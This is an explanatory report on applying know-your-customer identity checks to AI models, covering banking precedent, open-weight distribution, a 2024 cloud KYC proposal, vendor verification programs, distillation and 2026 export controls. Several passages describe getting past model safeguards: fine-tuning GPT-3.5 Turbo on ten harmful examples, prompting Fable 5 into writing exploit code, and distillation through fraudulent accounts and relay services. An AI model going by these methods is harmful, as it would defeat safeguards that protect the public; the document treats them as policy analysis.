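# Know-Your-Customer Rules for AI Models and Their Effect on Fine-Tuning and Sharing

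## How identity checks work and how AI models are passed on

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a supplier to establish who a customer is before doing business with them and, in most versions, to keep monitoring them afterwards. The rules began in banking as a way to combat money laundering. Governments and AI companies have since started to adopt them for AI, out of concern that a capable model may help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. It is fairly easy to see how the rules would work when a company runs the model on its own computers and customers log in, but harder when the company publishes the model as a file, because anyone who has the file can alter it, copy it and pass it on, and the company may never know who they are.

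### The steps of a bank's check

The US Congress passed the law now known as the Bank Secrecy Act in October 1970, after growing reports of people carrying bags of cash of doubtful origin into banks, according to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act History and Law* (2006). The act required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, identify the people making them and keep records. Later laws made money laundering a federal crime, extended the duties to car dealers, required banks to report suspicious activity and, with the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, tightened customer identification, according to *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the act. US banks did not have to identify the owners of companies that banked with them until May 2018, nearly fifty years after the original act, according to FinCEN's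 *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026).

The international template for identity checks comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its rule, which its Caribbean counterpart (CFATF) publishes as *Recommendation 10*, bars financial institutions from keeping anonymous accounts and specifies what they must learn about their customers.

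A US bank starts by collecting identifying details from any customer who wants to open an account. The current regulation, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires a name, an address and an identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person. A foreigner can give a passport number. A foreign business without an identification number must provide another government document certifying that it exists.

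The bank then verifies the details against evidence other than the customer's word, such as a passport, articles of incorporation, a credit agency's records or a reference from another bank. The bank needs only "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", and it may finish verification within a reasonable time after the account opens. The European Union is still settling what should count as verification. *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (Liang, 2026) describes draft standards that cover paper documents, electronic identity credentials and other ways of signing up a customer online.

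Since a company can hide the people behind it, the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. FinCEN counts every individual who holds at least 25 percent of the equity, plus one individual who runs the business. If a company has five equal shareholders, each holds only 20 percent, so the bank records only the manager. Banks used to repeat this check every time a company opened an account. In February 2026 FinCEN relaxed the rule, and banks must now do the check only when a company opens its first account, when they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier answers, or when their own risk procedures call for it.

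The bank then screens the customer against government lists of known or suspected terrorists and lists kept under sanctions law. El Harras and Salahddine (2025), in their review of compliance technology, *Tracking financial crime through code and law*, note that the screening also covers beneficial owners and that an institution may not maintain a relationship with anyone on a blacklist.

After that, FATF expects the bank to monitor transactions for as long as the relationship lasts and to check that they fit what it knows of the customer's business. In practice, according to El Harras and Salahddine, software flags odd transactions, a compliance officer reviews them, and unexplained ones go to a national financial intelligence unit. They name false alarms as a key difficulty. The bank keeps the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, and its verification notes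 for five years after writing them. It also needs procedures for refusing an account, limiting its use or closing it when it cannot work out who the customer is. FATF, by contrast, would have the institution turn the customer away or end the relationship.

FATF allows lighter checks where the risk is low and requires heavier ones where it is high, and it gives business conducted at a distance as an example of higher risk. Institutions generally don't have to check a walk-in customer making a single transaction below 15,000 dollars or euros, unless they suspect something or the transaction is a wire transfer.

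The rules' reliance on accounts is fairly rigid. Under the US identification rule, FinCEN explains, a customer is a person who "opens a new account". A bank also needs an account to monitor or close, and the five-year period for keeping a customer's details starts only when the account ends. If a bank discovers in March that a customer lied in January, it can still act, because the customer has to keep coming back to the bank to use the money.

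### Identity, permission and conduct

People use "KYC" loosely to cover three questions: who someone is, whether they are allowed to have something, and what they do with it. US regulators treat these questions separately. In joint guidance on the identification rule, FinCEN and the banking agencies warned that a good identification program would not by itself satisfy a bank's duties to report suspicious activity or obey sanctions regulations.

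Answering one question often doesn't answer the others. A genuine passport establishes a name and a nationality, but not whether its holder will commit fraud. Some permission questions hardly require a name. California's new child-safety laws, for example, depend on a user's age (McConvey, *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, 2026), and a supplier could in principle learn that someone is over eighteen without learning anything else. Other permission questions can't be answered until the supplier has checked identity. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company disabled them altogether (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) attributes this to the difficulty of restricting use by nationality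 alone.

Investigators sometimes identify people from their conduct. In *Papers at the Front Door*, a personal newsletter, Avis (2026) relays the security firm CrowdStrike's account of a man who attacked South Korean financial firms with an open-source hacking tool and several commercial AI models. CrowdStrike traced him, with moderate confidence, through folders he had left open on the internet. Avis concludes that an identity register for AI users would have done no better. That is probably right in this case, but the man was unusually careless, so his case is weak evidence about attackers who take precautions.

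Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which Avis also describes, addresses all three questions of identity, permission and conduct. Anthropic's everyday models block most cybersecurity work, and an organization can apply to the program to have the blocks lifted. Anthropic verifies every applicant, grants access in one of three tiers, and retains the organization's data to watch for misuse. It can monitor use this way because customers reach the models through a service that Anthropic runs.

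### What a model is, and how people get hold of one

Current AI models consist mostly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, software runs many examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs meet the developer's objective. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files and knows the architecture (the design that determines how the numbers combine) has a working copy of the model.

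With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people send in questions through a website or an API, an interface by which one program calls another. With an open-weight model, the developer lets the public download the weights. NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, examined the effects of making weights public in a report it wrote under a 2023 executive order.

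Recipients can change a model in several ways. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, such as text in a language the original developer neglected. They can also prune it by removing some of its weights, quantize it by storing each weight as a less precise number, or merge it with other models. Each method produces a derivative, a new model made from the old one's weights, and normally takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch.

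Quantization lets more people run a model by reducing the memory its weights need. Kolibri, an open-weight model that the German laboratory Aleph Alpha released in October 2026, has 78 billion parameters, according to Avis. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the model takes up 156 gigabytes and needs specialized hardware. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 39 gigabytes, which a well-equipped workstation can hold.

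NTIA points out that an adversary can use the same fine-tuning techniques to remove a model's safeguards and then distribute the altered version freely. Later changes can also make a model more capable. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in general-purpose AI come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. This finding mainly concerns leading systems, but it makes it harder to treat everyone who handles a model after its first developer as only a user.

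The developer also loses control of what it has released. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers publish model files for others to download, can delete a file, but people who already have it can go on sharing it. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party that could stop the sharing. Because recipients can run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer can't see their data or what they use the model for. Hospitals and banks often want this privacy, and so do people with something to hide. However, NTIA notes that very large or heavily used models tend to need commercial data centers, which makes legal tools such as takedown requests easier to apply to them than to a small model on a laptop.

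Hosted models can also be misused or copied. Users find prompts that get around the safeguards, and some providers let customers fine-tune through the API. Someone can distill a model by training a new one on its answers, without using its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this. According to Avis, the companies noticed by monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns of use. They would have learned little from the customers' names alone.

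Between hosted use and free download lie several other arrangements.

| How the developer releases the model | What the recipient gets | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted use, by website or API | Answers | Watch use, suspend an account, withdraw the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A customized version on the provider's computers | All of the above, and inspect the training examples |
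| Weights for vetted recipients only | A copy, under an agreement | Choose the recipients and hold them to the agreement |
| Gated download | A copy, after accepting terms, giving information or gaining approval | Keep a list of who asked, and turn down later requests |
| Free download | A copy, at once | Take down its own file and enforce the license, where it learns of a breach |

Developers combine these approaches. Some release a model in stages, starting with a few recipients and widening access as researchers learn about the risks. Some publish a base model openly and sell a customized version as a closed product. Many attach a license that restricts use or redistribution, though NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce.

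The biggest change in the table comes when a copy of the model leaves the developer's computers. While the model stays hosted, a KYC scheme can work much as it does in a bank. Once a copy has left, a check can still establish who received it, but the developer has no account through which to monitor its use or cut off access.

### One model in five pairs of hands

In an invented but ordinary case, a laboratory trains a general language model and publishes the weights. A developer downloads them and fine-tunes the model on medical notes to turn doctors' dictation into tidy records. A hobbyist finds the result too big for her home computer, so she quantizes it and uploads the smaller version under a new name. A hosting site stores all three versions and lets visitors download them. A clinic downloads the smallest one and runs it on a machine with no internet connection, so that patient data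 stays in the building.

Who has a customer in this chain depends on how "customer" is defined. If having an account makes someone a customer, the hosting site has at least two, the developer and the hobbyist, who needed accounts to upload. The clinic may not be one, if the site lets visitors download without signing in. The laboratory made the model that the clinic depends on but has never heard of the clinic. The hobbyist supplied the clinic in the ordinary sense of the word, but she took no money, signed nothing and does not know that the clinic exists. The developer took a model from the laboratory and passed one on to the hobbyist without dealing with either.

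Correspondent banking offers a precedent for such chains, since one bank provides services to another and, through it, to customers it never meets. But the definition that the Bank for International Settlements takes from FATF covers relationships of an "ongoing, repetitive nature" and excludes one-off transactions, and a download looks much more like a one-off transaction. Under the rules in eCFR, US banks may also rely on a check that another institution has already made, if a federal regulator supervises that institution and it certifies every year, under contract, that it is running its anti-money-laundering program. No one between the laboratory and the clinic has signed such a contract. Whether the laboratory, the site, the developer or the hobbyist has a customer depends on whether having one requires an account, a payment, a continuing relationship, or only handing over the goods.

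### Which duties exist in December 2026

Banks are legally required to check their customers' identities, but no general law, in the United States at least, appears to require anyone to check the identity of a person who downloads model weights. The closest federal measure would require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced it in January 2024, and *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted. On June 30, the Commerce Department withdrew the June 2026 order to Anthropic, as Cybersecurity News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

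Several binding rules impose related requirements, but they don't require identity checks on people who download models. A 2025 export rule summarized by the law firm Miller & Chevalier includes a "Know Your Customer" vetting form, but it concerns advanced chips. California's checks on chatbot users cover only their age. An Illinois law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 will require large developers to guard their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. That duty is separate from identifying the people to whom a developer chooses to give the weights.

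Anthropic's verification program is company policy, which it can change at any time. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law. People also debate banning open-weight models outright, and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could carry out such a ban.

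## Who the customer is when a model is rented, fine-tuned or resold

The most complete draft of an AI-related identity-check requirement applies to companies that rent out computers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who train large AI models. It defines a customer as anyone who "contracts with an IaaS provider to create or maintain an IaaS Account". In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider rents out processing power, storage or networks, and the customer decides what software to run on them. An account is a formal business relationship in which the provider records the transactions.

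Someone can be a customer under that definition without paying, because the proposal counts free trials as a service. A contract and an account make someone a customer, and a clinic that downloads a model without signing in has neither.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

The proposal began as a measure against hackers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the notice that introduced it, describes foreign attackers who rent American servers, carry out attacks and move to other rented servers before investigators can trace them. Some rent through foreign resellers, who may not track their customers' identities. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identification rules on January 19, 2021. President Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023 added the parts about foreign resellers and large training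 runs.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for checks on AI training that same October, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They argued that a government that limits sales of AI chips can do little once the chips have shipped, whereas a cloud provider can limit a customer's computing power or cut the customer off at any time. They wanted providers to keep records and report high-risk customers above some threshold of computing power. The threshold was meant to leave ordinary developers alone, and the government would adjust it as the technology advanced. Much the same applies to models, since a company can cut off a customer who uses a model it hosts but not one who has downloaded it.

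Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would collect the customer's legal name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the places from which the customer will use the service. It would also record the date, time and IP address (the number that identifies a device on the internet) of each login. The department left out passport and other national identification numbers after public comments persuaded it that verifying them would be unnecessary and very burdensome. Banks must collect such a number even from foreigners, though their identity checks require less data on where and when customers use their accounts. The provider would then verify the details, using documents or other means, until it had the same "reasonable belief" about the customer's identity that US banking rules require.

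The proposal also covers beneficial owners, with the same 25 percent threshold that banks use. Besides those owners, a bank records only one person who runs the business, while a cloud provider would have to record everyone with substantial control, which could be several people. The department asked the public how to define "substantial control."

A provider would have to find out whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the rest of the identification rules would not apply. The provider can't know this without checking, so the proposal requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person. The term includes any person located in the United States, so a Chinese citizen who rents servers from an apartment in Ohio would qualify. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models used nationality instead and would have treated the same person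 as foreign.

The proposal treats resellers separately, and defines a foreign reseller as a foreign person who opens an account in order to supply the service to someone else. The US provider would have to ensure that each foreign reseller ran its own identification program, give the department a copy of that program within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had left problems unfixed. US resellers would count as providers themselves, though they could adopt the identification program of the company whose service they resell. Providers would therefore pass the identification duty to resellers by contract, roughly as banks do in correspondent banking, and would be responsible for foreign resellers even though they don't deal directly with those resellers' customers.

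Each provider would certify its program to the department every year. The filing would list its foreign resellers, describe the tools it uses to detect large training runs, and give the number of foreign customers it had failed to verify. For each of those customers, it would also give the date the account was opened and the date the provider would close it if the customer remained unverified. The department evidently expected some customers to use accounts before providers had verified them, and it asked for comments on whether to allow that at all. Providers would keep their records for two years after an account was closed or last used, while banks keep theirs for five.

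If a foreign company arranged to train a model large enough to qualify, the provider would have to report it to the department within 15 days. If the company had gone through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have 15 days to tell the provider, and the provider would have to tell the department within 30 days of the arrangement. The report would name the customer and its owners, estimate the number of calculations in the training run, give the start and finish dates and the type of chip, and describe how the customer protects the finished weights. A provider that avoided finding out about the training would still be liable, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. The department left the definition of a large enough model to later rules. The 2023 order had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, along with a condition about the size of the computing cluster.

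One provision shows that, for ordinary hacking, the department was prepared to accept good monitoring in place of identity checks. A provider could be exempted from the checks if it ran an approved program to detect abuse, with procedures for spotting warning signs, watching suspicious accounts and closing them. Cooperation with the police would count in its favor. An exempt provider would still have to report training runs.

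When the department asked for views in 2021, it received 21 responses. Some commenters argued that hackers are skilled enough to get around identity checks, and most said that compliance would be a burden. In April 2024 the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), a trade group, joined other associations in asking the department to reconsider. The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure assumes that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells cloud services, which the department thought unlikely.

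The point about savvy hackers holds for someone who needs a server for a weekend, since a stolen card and a false name may last that long. It is weaker for someone training a very large model, because a run of that size ties up thousands of chips for weeks, costs millions of dollars, and is hard to move halfway through if the provider shuts the account. Egan and Heim's threshold would have put the checks where they are hardest to evade, while the department's proposal applied them to every foreign account and added the training report.

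Nearly three years later, no final rule appears to have followed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, including its instruction to cover foreign resellers and training runs. The revocation did not affect his own 2021 order, so there is still a basis for simple identity checks but no rule to implement them.

The government has since also used chip export controls to restrict access to cloud computing. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires an export license for advanced chips when the seller knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for significant computing power is roughly 760 Nvidia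 H100 chips, counted across data centers that work as one. The rule aims to stop firms from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

This is an export control that works through licenses, but an operator can hardly comply without finding out who owns its larger customers. Morrison Foerster advises data centers to review their customer checks for that reason. Operators must trace ownership through the chain of companies to the ultimate parent, whereas the 2024 proposal was concerned with individuals who had 25 percent or substantial control. The rule therefore covers a subsidiary in Singapore with a parent in Shenzhen, regardless of who its shareholders are.

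### What AI companies check by choice

Neither measure covers people who rent a model. The 2024 proposal applies to services that let customers run software of their choice. Someone who sends questions to a model through a chatbot or an API runs only the model already on the provider's machines. On a plain reading, an AI company that sells answers isn't an infrastructure provider, and the rule would not have required checks on its customers even if it had become final. AI companies have written their own policies to fill the gap.

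OpenAI introduced organization verification for its API in April 2025. Someone at the organization had to show a government-issued identity document from a country that OpenAI serves, and one document could verify only one organization every 90 days. Verification unlocked OpenAI's most advanced models and some features of others. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. Because the document identified a person rather than the organization, the check established that a real person had vouched for the account but not who owned the company, which a bank would also check.

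Other programs check customers more closely and give them fewer restrictions in return. OpenAI's August 2025 description of GPT-5 included a special access program for life scientists, under which vetted customers in areas such as biodefense could use a version with fewer restrictions on biology. In February 2026 the company began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which made it easier to do security work that would otherwise have triggered automatic safeguards. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could apply for whole teams. Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program, and its terms have covered identity verification since July 2026.

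Vetting for these programs has to cover more than identity. A passport can't show that its holder works in a laboratory with proper safety procedures, or that a security tester has permission to attack a client's network. An applicant's employer, stated purpose and some record of past work are much better evidence. Providers also have to keep monitoring accounts after vetting, so that they can withdraw access if, for example, someone using a vetted biologist's account starts asking how to make a pathogen spread more easily.

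These are all company policies, and a customer who dislikes one provider's check can often find a comparable model elsewhere, perhaps one they can download without an account.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model never receives the weights. The customer uploads a file of examples, the provider trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer then sends questions to that version as they would to any other model. Because the customer uses one account throughout, they are no harder to identify than an ordinary user, but they have more power to change how the model behaves.

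Removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning can cost very little. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The resulting model complied with almost any harmful instruction. They also found that harmless training data could weaken the safeguards somewhat, so a customer may do damage unintentionally, which an identity check would not prevent.

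At least one provider has asked more of customers who fine-tune. In May 2025 OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of its o4-mini model to verified organizations. In this method the customer supplies a way of grading answers, and training pushes the model toward answers that score well. Since 2023, paying developers had been able to use a simpler kind of fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples, without providing an identity document. For that kind, OpenAI relied on automated systems to screen the training examples for unsafe content.

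Inspection suits hosted fine-tuning because the provider holds the training file and can test the finished model before anyone uses it. But a customer who wants to remove safeguards can choose examples that look innocent individually. When screening fails, a verified identity lets the provider ban the customer and makes it harder for the same person to return under another name. A sensible provider would probably ask for identification when a customer's fine-tuning can change a powerful model substantially, but not when a shop wants product descriptions in its house style.

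The 2024 proposal would have handled fine-tuning awkwardly. It defines training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes fine-tuning. Whether a fine-tuning job would trigger a report depends on what the later rules counted. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ calculations, more than twenty million times below the stopgap threshold of 10²⁶. If the rules counted only the new training, practically no fine-tuning would be reported. If they counted all the training that had gone into the model, a foreign customer who briefly fine-tuned a very large model could trigger a report to the Commerce Department.

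The proposal is clearer about who would have to report. In one of its examples, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign company, and the specifications grow until the model meets the criteria for reporting. In another, the US company does such training in a building owned by a third firm, and the report is due from the company that does the training, not from the building's owner.

### The people behind the account

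All these checks apply to the account holder. Often that is the person using the model, so the check works as intended. But in several ordinary business arrangements, someone other than the account holder uses the model.

When a developer builds an app with a million users on a hosted model, the model's provider has a contract with the developer but not with the users. If the app turns photographs of a fridge into recipes, the developer writes the model's instructions and a user can do little harm with it, so the provider's check identifies the person who matters. If the app passes whatever users type straight to the model, the check still identifies only the developer, who may be honest and doesn't know what a given user is doing. The provider can suspend the developer's account, but that cuts off every user because of one person's conduct.

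OpenAI offers a more precise tool, which lets developers attach a stable code for the end user to each request. It advises them to make the code by scrambling the user's name or email address. When OpenAI detects misuse, it can tell the developer which code was attached to the requests, and the developer can deal with the user without OpenAI learning the user's name. This depends on the developer's honesty, because a developer who wants to protect a bad customer can change the code.

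A gateway is a reseller that offers access to many companies' models through one account. Its customers may have no contract with those companies. An AI company that verifies the gateway learns the gateway's name but not who is using the model. Under the approach of the 2024 proposal, the gateway would check its customers, as a provider if it were American and under contract if it were foreign. This would work if the gateway wanted to comply, but some gateways exist to serve customers who want to avoid such checks. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defense agency CISA described gray-market services known as "transfer stations", which relay requests to American models for customers who are barred from using them directly, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

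It isn't always obvious whether an app is also a gateway. The proposal counts someone as a reseller if they offer the service onward "in whole or in part". A chat app that adds a logo and a monthly fee offers practically the whole model, while the recipe app offers only a small part of it. Anyone who adapted the definition to AI models would have to say how much of the model may pass through before the developer takes on a reseller's duties, which would matter a great deal to the developer with a million users.

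A contractor with several clients is an easier case in one respect, because the person typing is the account holder. Suppose an American consultant fine-tunes hosted models for a bank, a hospital and a foreign trading company. The provider has the right name if the consultant misuses the model, but not if the trading company is the one with bad intentions. Looking for beneficial owners wouldn't identify the trading company either, because it doesn't own the consultant's business. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider that knew about the foreign client would have had to report a large training run done for it, even though the account was American and exempt from verification, because the reporting rule covered transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person". For smaller runs, the provider would have to ask its customers whom they were working for and rely on the answer.

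### Why distillation became a reason to check identity

The gap between the account holder and the real user is widest in distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its Claude models to improve their own. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a month or two. A few accounts may have been used much more heavily, but many of the 24,000 could have passed for ordinary customers if someone had checked them one at a time.

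Anthropic is an interested party because it is accusing its competitors. The US government has since made a similar accusation. According to eSecurity Planet, the September advisory says that the campaigns had begun by late 2024 and that the companies obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They allegedly spread their requests across the developers' own APIs, cloud companies, aggregators and transfer stations.

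Distillation is a standard technique that laboratories use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It can also be legitimate between companies. OpenAI let business customers distill its models on its own platform, while its terms forbade them to train other models on the answers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*, which covered the first accusations against DeepSeek. The same thousand questions about organic chemistry could come from a customer testing a product, a customer distilling with permission, or a rival, and the text of any single question may not reveal which.

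AI companies need to know who their customers are to enforce their own rules about who can use their models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to subsidiaries of Chinese companies elsewhere, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. A company can imperfectly enforce the ban on access in China by checking where requests come from, but that check won't identify a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. A subsidiary in Dublin has a Dublin address and bank account, so the company would have to investigate its ownership to find the parent in Beijing. Banks have long faced this problem of identifying the beneficial owner, which is why a company worried about distillation starts to consider the same kinds of checks.

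A more practical reason to check identity is that closing a fraudulent account achieves little if its owner can open another in five minutes. A check makes each replacement harder to open. OpenAI lets an identity document verify only one organization every 90 days, so verifying 24,000 organizations within 90 days would have required 24,000 documents. An operation that couldn't get that many would have to send more traffic through each account, which is easier to spot.

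A transfer station might well obtain the identities it needs to open accounts, or obtain the accounts ready-made. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that experts describe campaigns run on burner accounts, resold accounts and false identities. Resold accounts are especially difficult for identity checks because the person who opened the account may be real, with a real passport and a clean record, and may have sold the login for a small sum. The check then returns a true name, but not that of the person using the account. A transfer station can also share a modest number of properly verified accounts among hundreds of customers.

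The three laboratories' prompts differed from normal use in their volume, structure and focus, according to Infosecurity Magazine. To detect this, a provider has to compare accounts for shared timing, similar questions and a common interest in whatever a rival would most like to copy. Identity records can help, for instance if they show that two hundred accounts share three payment cards. The case for identity checks against distillation is therefore fairly modest. They raise the price of each account and provide one more clue for linking accounts. The increase depends on what a verified account sells for on the gray market.

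### What the 2026 bills would and would not require

Two bills in Congress deal with distillation, and neither would oblige an AI company to check anyone's identity.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced in April, targets people who distill models and those who sell them accounts. The State Department would have 180 days to identify foreign entities that had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. It would publish their names on an AI Model Extraction Attackers List. The Commerce Department would set up a confidential channel for companies to report attacks voluntarily and publish advice on detecting them. A committee of agencies would decide whether to add entities named in later assessments to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, and the president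 could freeze any named entity's assets in the United States.

Under the bill, extracting a model's capabilities without authorization to build or improve another model counts as an attack if it circumvents access controls, including identity verification, uses fraudulent credentials, or breaches terms that forbid training on the model's answers. This gives a company's own rules some legal weight. A company that demands a passport and receives a forged one would have a clear case to take to the government, but one that checks nothing could still rely on its terms of service. The bill therefore gives companies a slight incentive to verify customers without making verification necessary.

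The bill also covers middlemen. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly sells or brokers accounts to people whose location bars them from a model. Services that disguise a user's location for free expression are exempt if they do nothing else. The bill applies only to foreign entities, so it would not cover an American who ran a transfer station from Nevada or an American company that distilled a competitor's model. It also covers only models whose owners keep the weights private, so downloading an open-weight model and training another on its answers is not an extraction attack under the bill.

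Sanctions could still indirectly create a duty to check customers. If the president froze the assets of a listed laboratory, American companies could no longer do business with it, and an AI provider would have good reason to screen its customers against the list, as banks already do. The screening would catch a laboratory that signed up under its own name, but the laboratories that Anthropic accused did not do that.

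The other bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is even less strict. According to Johnson, who reported on it in October 2026, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing and collaboration around open models. One of the sponsors, Representative Pat Harrigan, argues that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10 percent of the cost. The standards might well recommend identity checks, but a company could ignore that advice if it found the checks too expensive or feared losing customers to a competitor with a quicker sign-up.

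If a bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

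## When giving access to a model counts as an export

For eighteen days in June 2026, Anthropic was under a Commerce Department order to keep two hosted models away from every foreign national, which it could hardly do without checking its customers. The department relied on export law, which it and Congress had built around goods, software and technical know-how. Lawyers disagree about whether someone who types a question into a chatbot receives any of these.

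The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover two kinds of export that matter for AI models. One is sending an item out of the country. The other, under the bureau's *§ 734.13 Export*, is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to the person's home country. An engineer in Boston who shows controlled blueprints to a visiting colleague from Brazil has exported them to Brazil. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology or source code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, but people on work or student visas usually are.

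An export doesn't always need a license, since the regulations let most ordinary items go to most countries without one. A supplier has to know a recipient's nationality only if it is exporting or releasing something and the license requirement depends on where the recipient comes from. Before June 2026, the usual reading of the rules gave these answers for the main ways of giving someone access to a model:

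| What the supplier does | Is it an export or release? | Must the supplier know the recipient's nationality? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers prompts | No, unless an answer itself contains controlled technical information | No |
| Lets a customer fine-tune on its servers | No, as long as the weights stay there | No, but it may not knowingly help certain weapons programs |
| Hands unpublished weights to a recipient | Yes, if it sends them abroad; probably, if it gives them to a foreign person in the United States | Only if the weights need a license; it must always screen the recipient and destination |
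| Publishes the weights | No, if anyone may have them and pass them on | No |

The best guide to hosted fine-tuning is a letter that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) wrote to a company that had asked about cloud computing. It said that selling computing power is not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and that the provider therefore need not ask about users' nationality. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model is in much the same position. But an American provider needs a license if it knows that its service will directly help someone build missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" is as broad here as in the 2024 cloud proposal. A provider that inspects its customers' training files for safety is more likely to acquire that knowledge, and can't then ignore it.

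Handing over weights is much closer to an ordinary export. A laboratory that sends unpublished weights to a partner in Toronto has sent an item abroad. If it gives them to a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office, it has probably made a deemed export, because deemed exports cover technology and source code, and the bureau classed weights as technology in 2025. The laboratory could argue that weights resemble object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read, which the deemed export rule doesn't cover. Given the bureau's classification, it would be unwise to rely on that argument.

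### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and a small group of partners used it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same.

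On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required a license before Anthropic gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order extended to its own foreign employees.

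The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a company that it needs a license for something, effective immediately. It had sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

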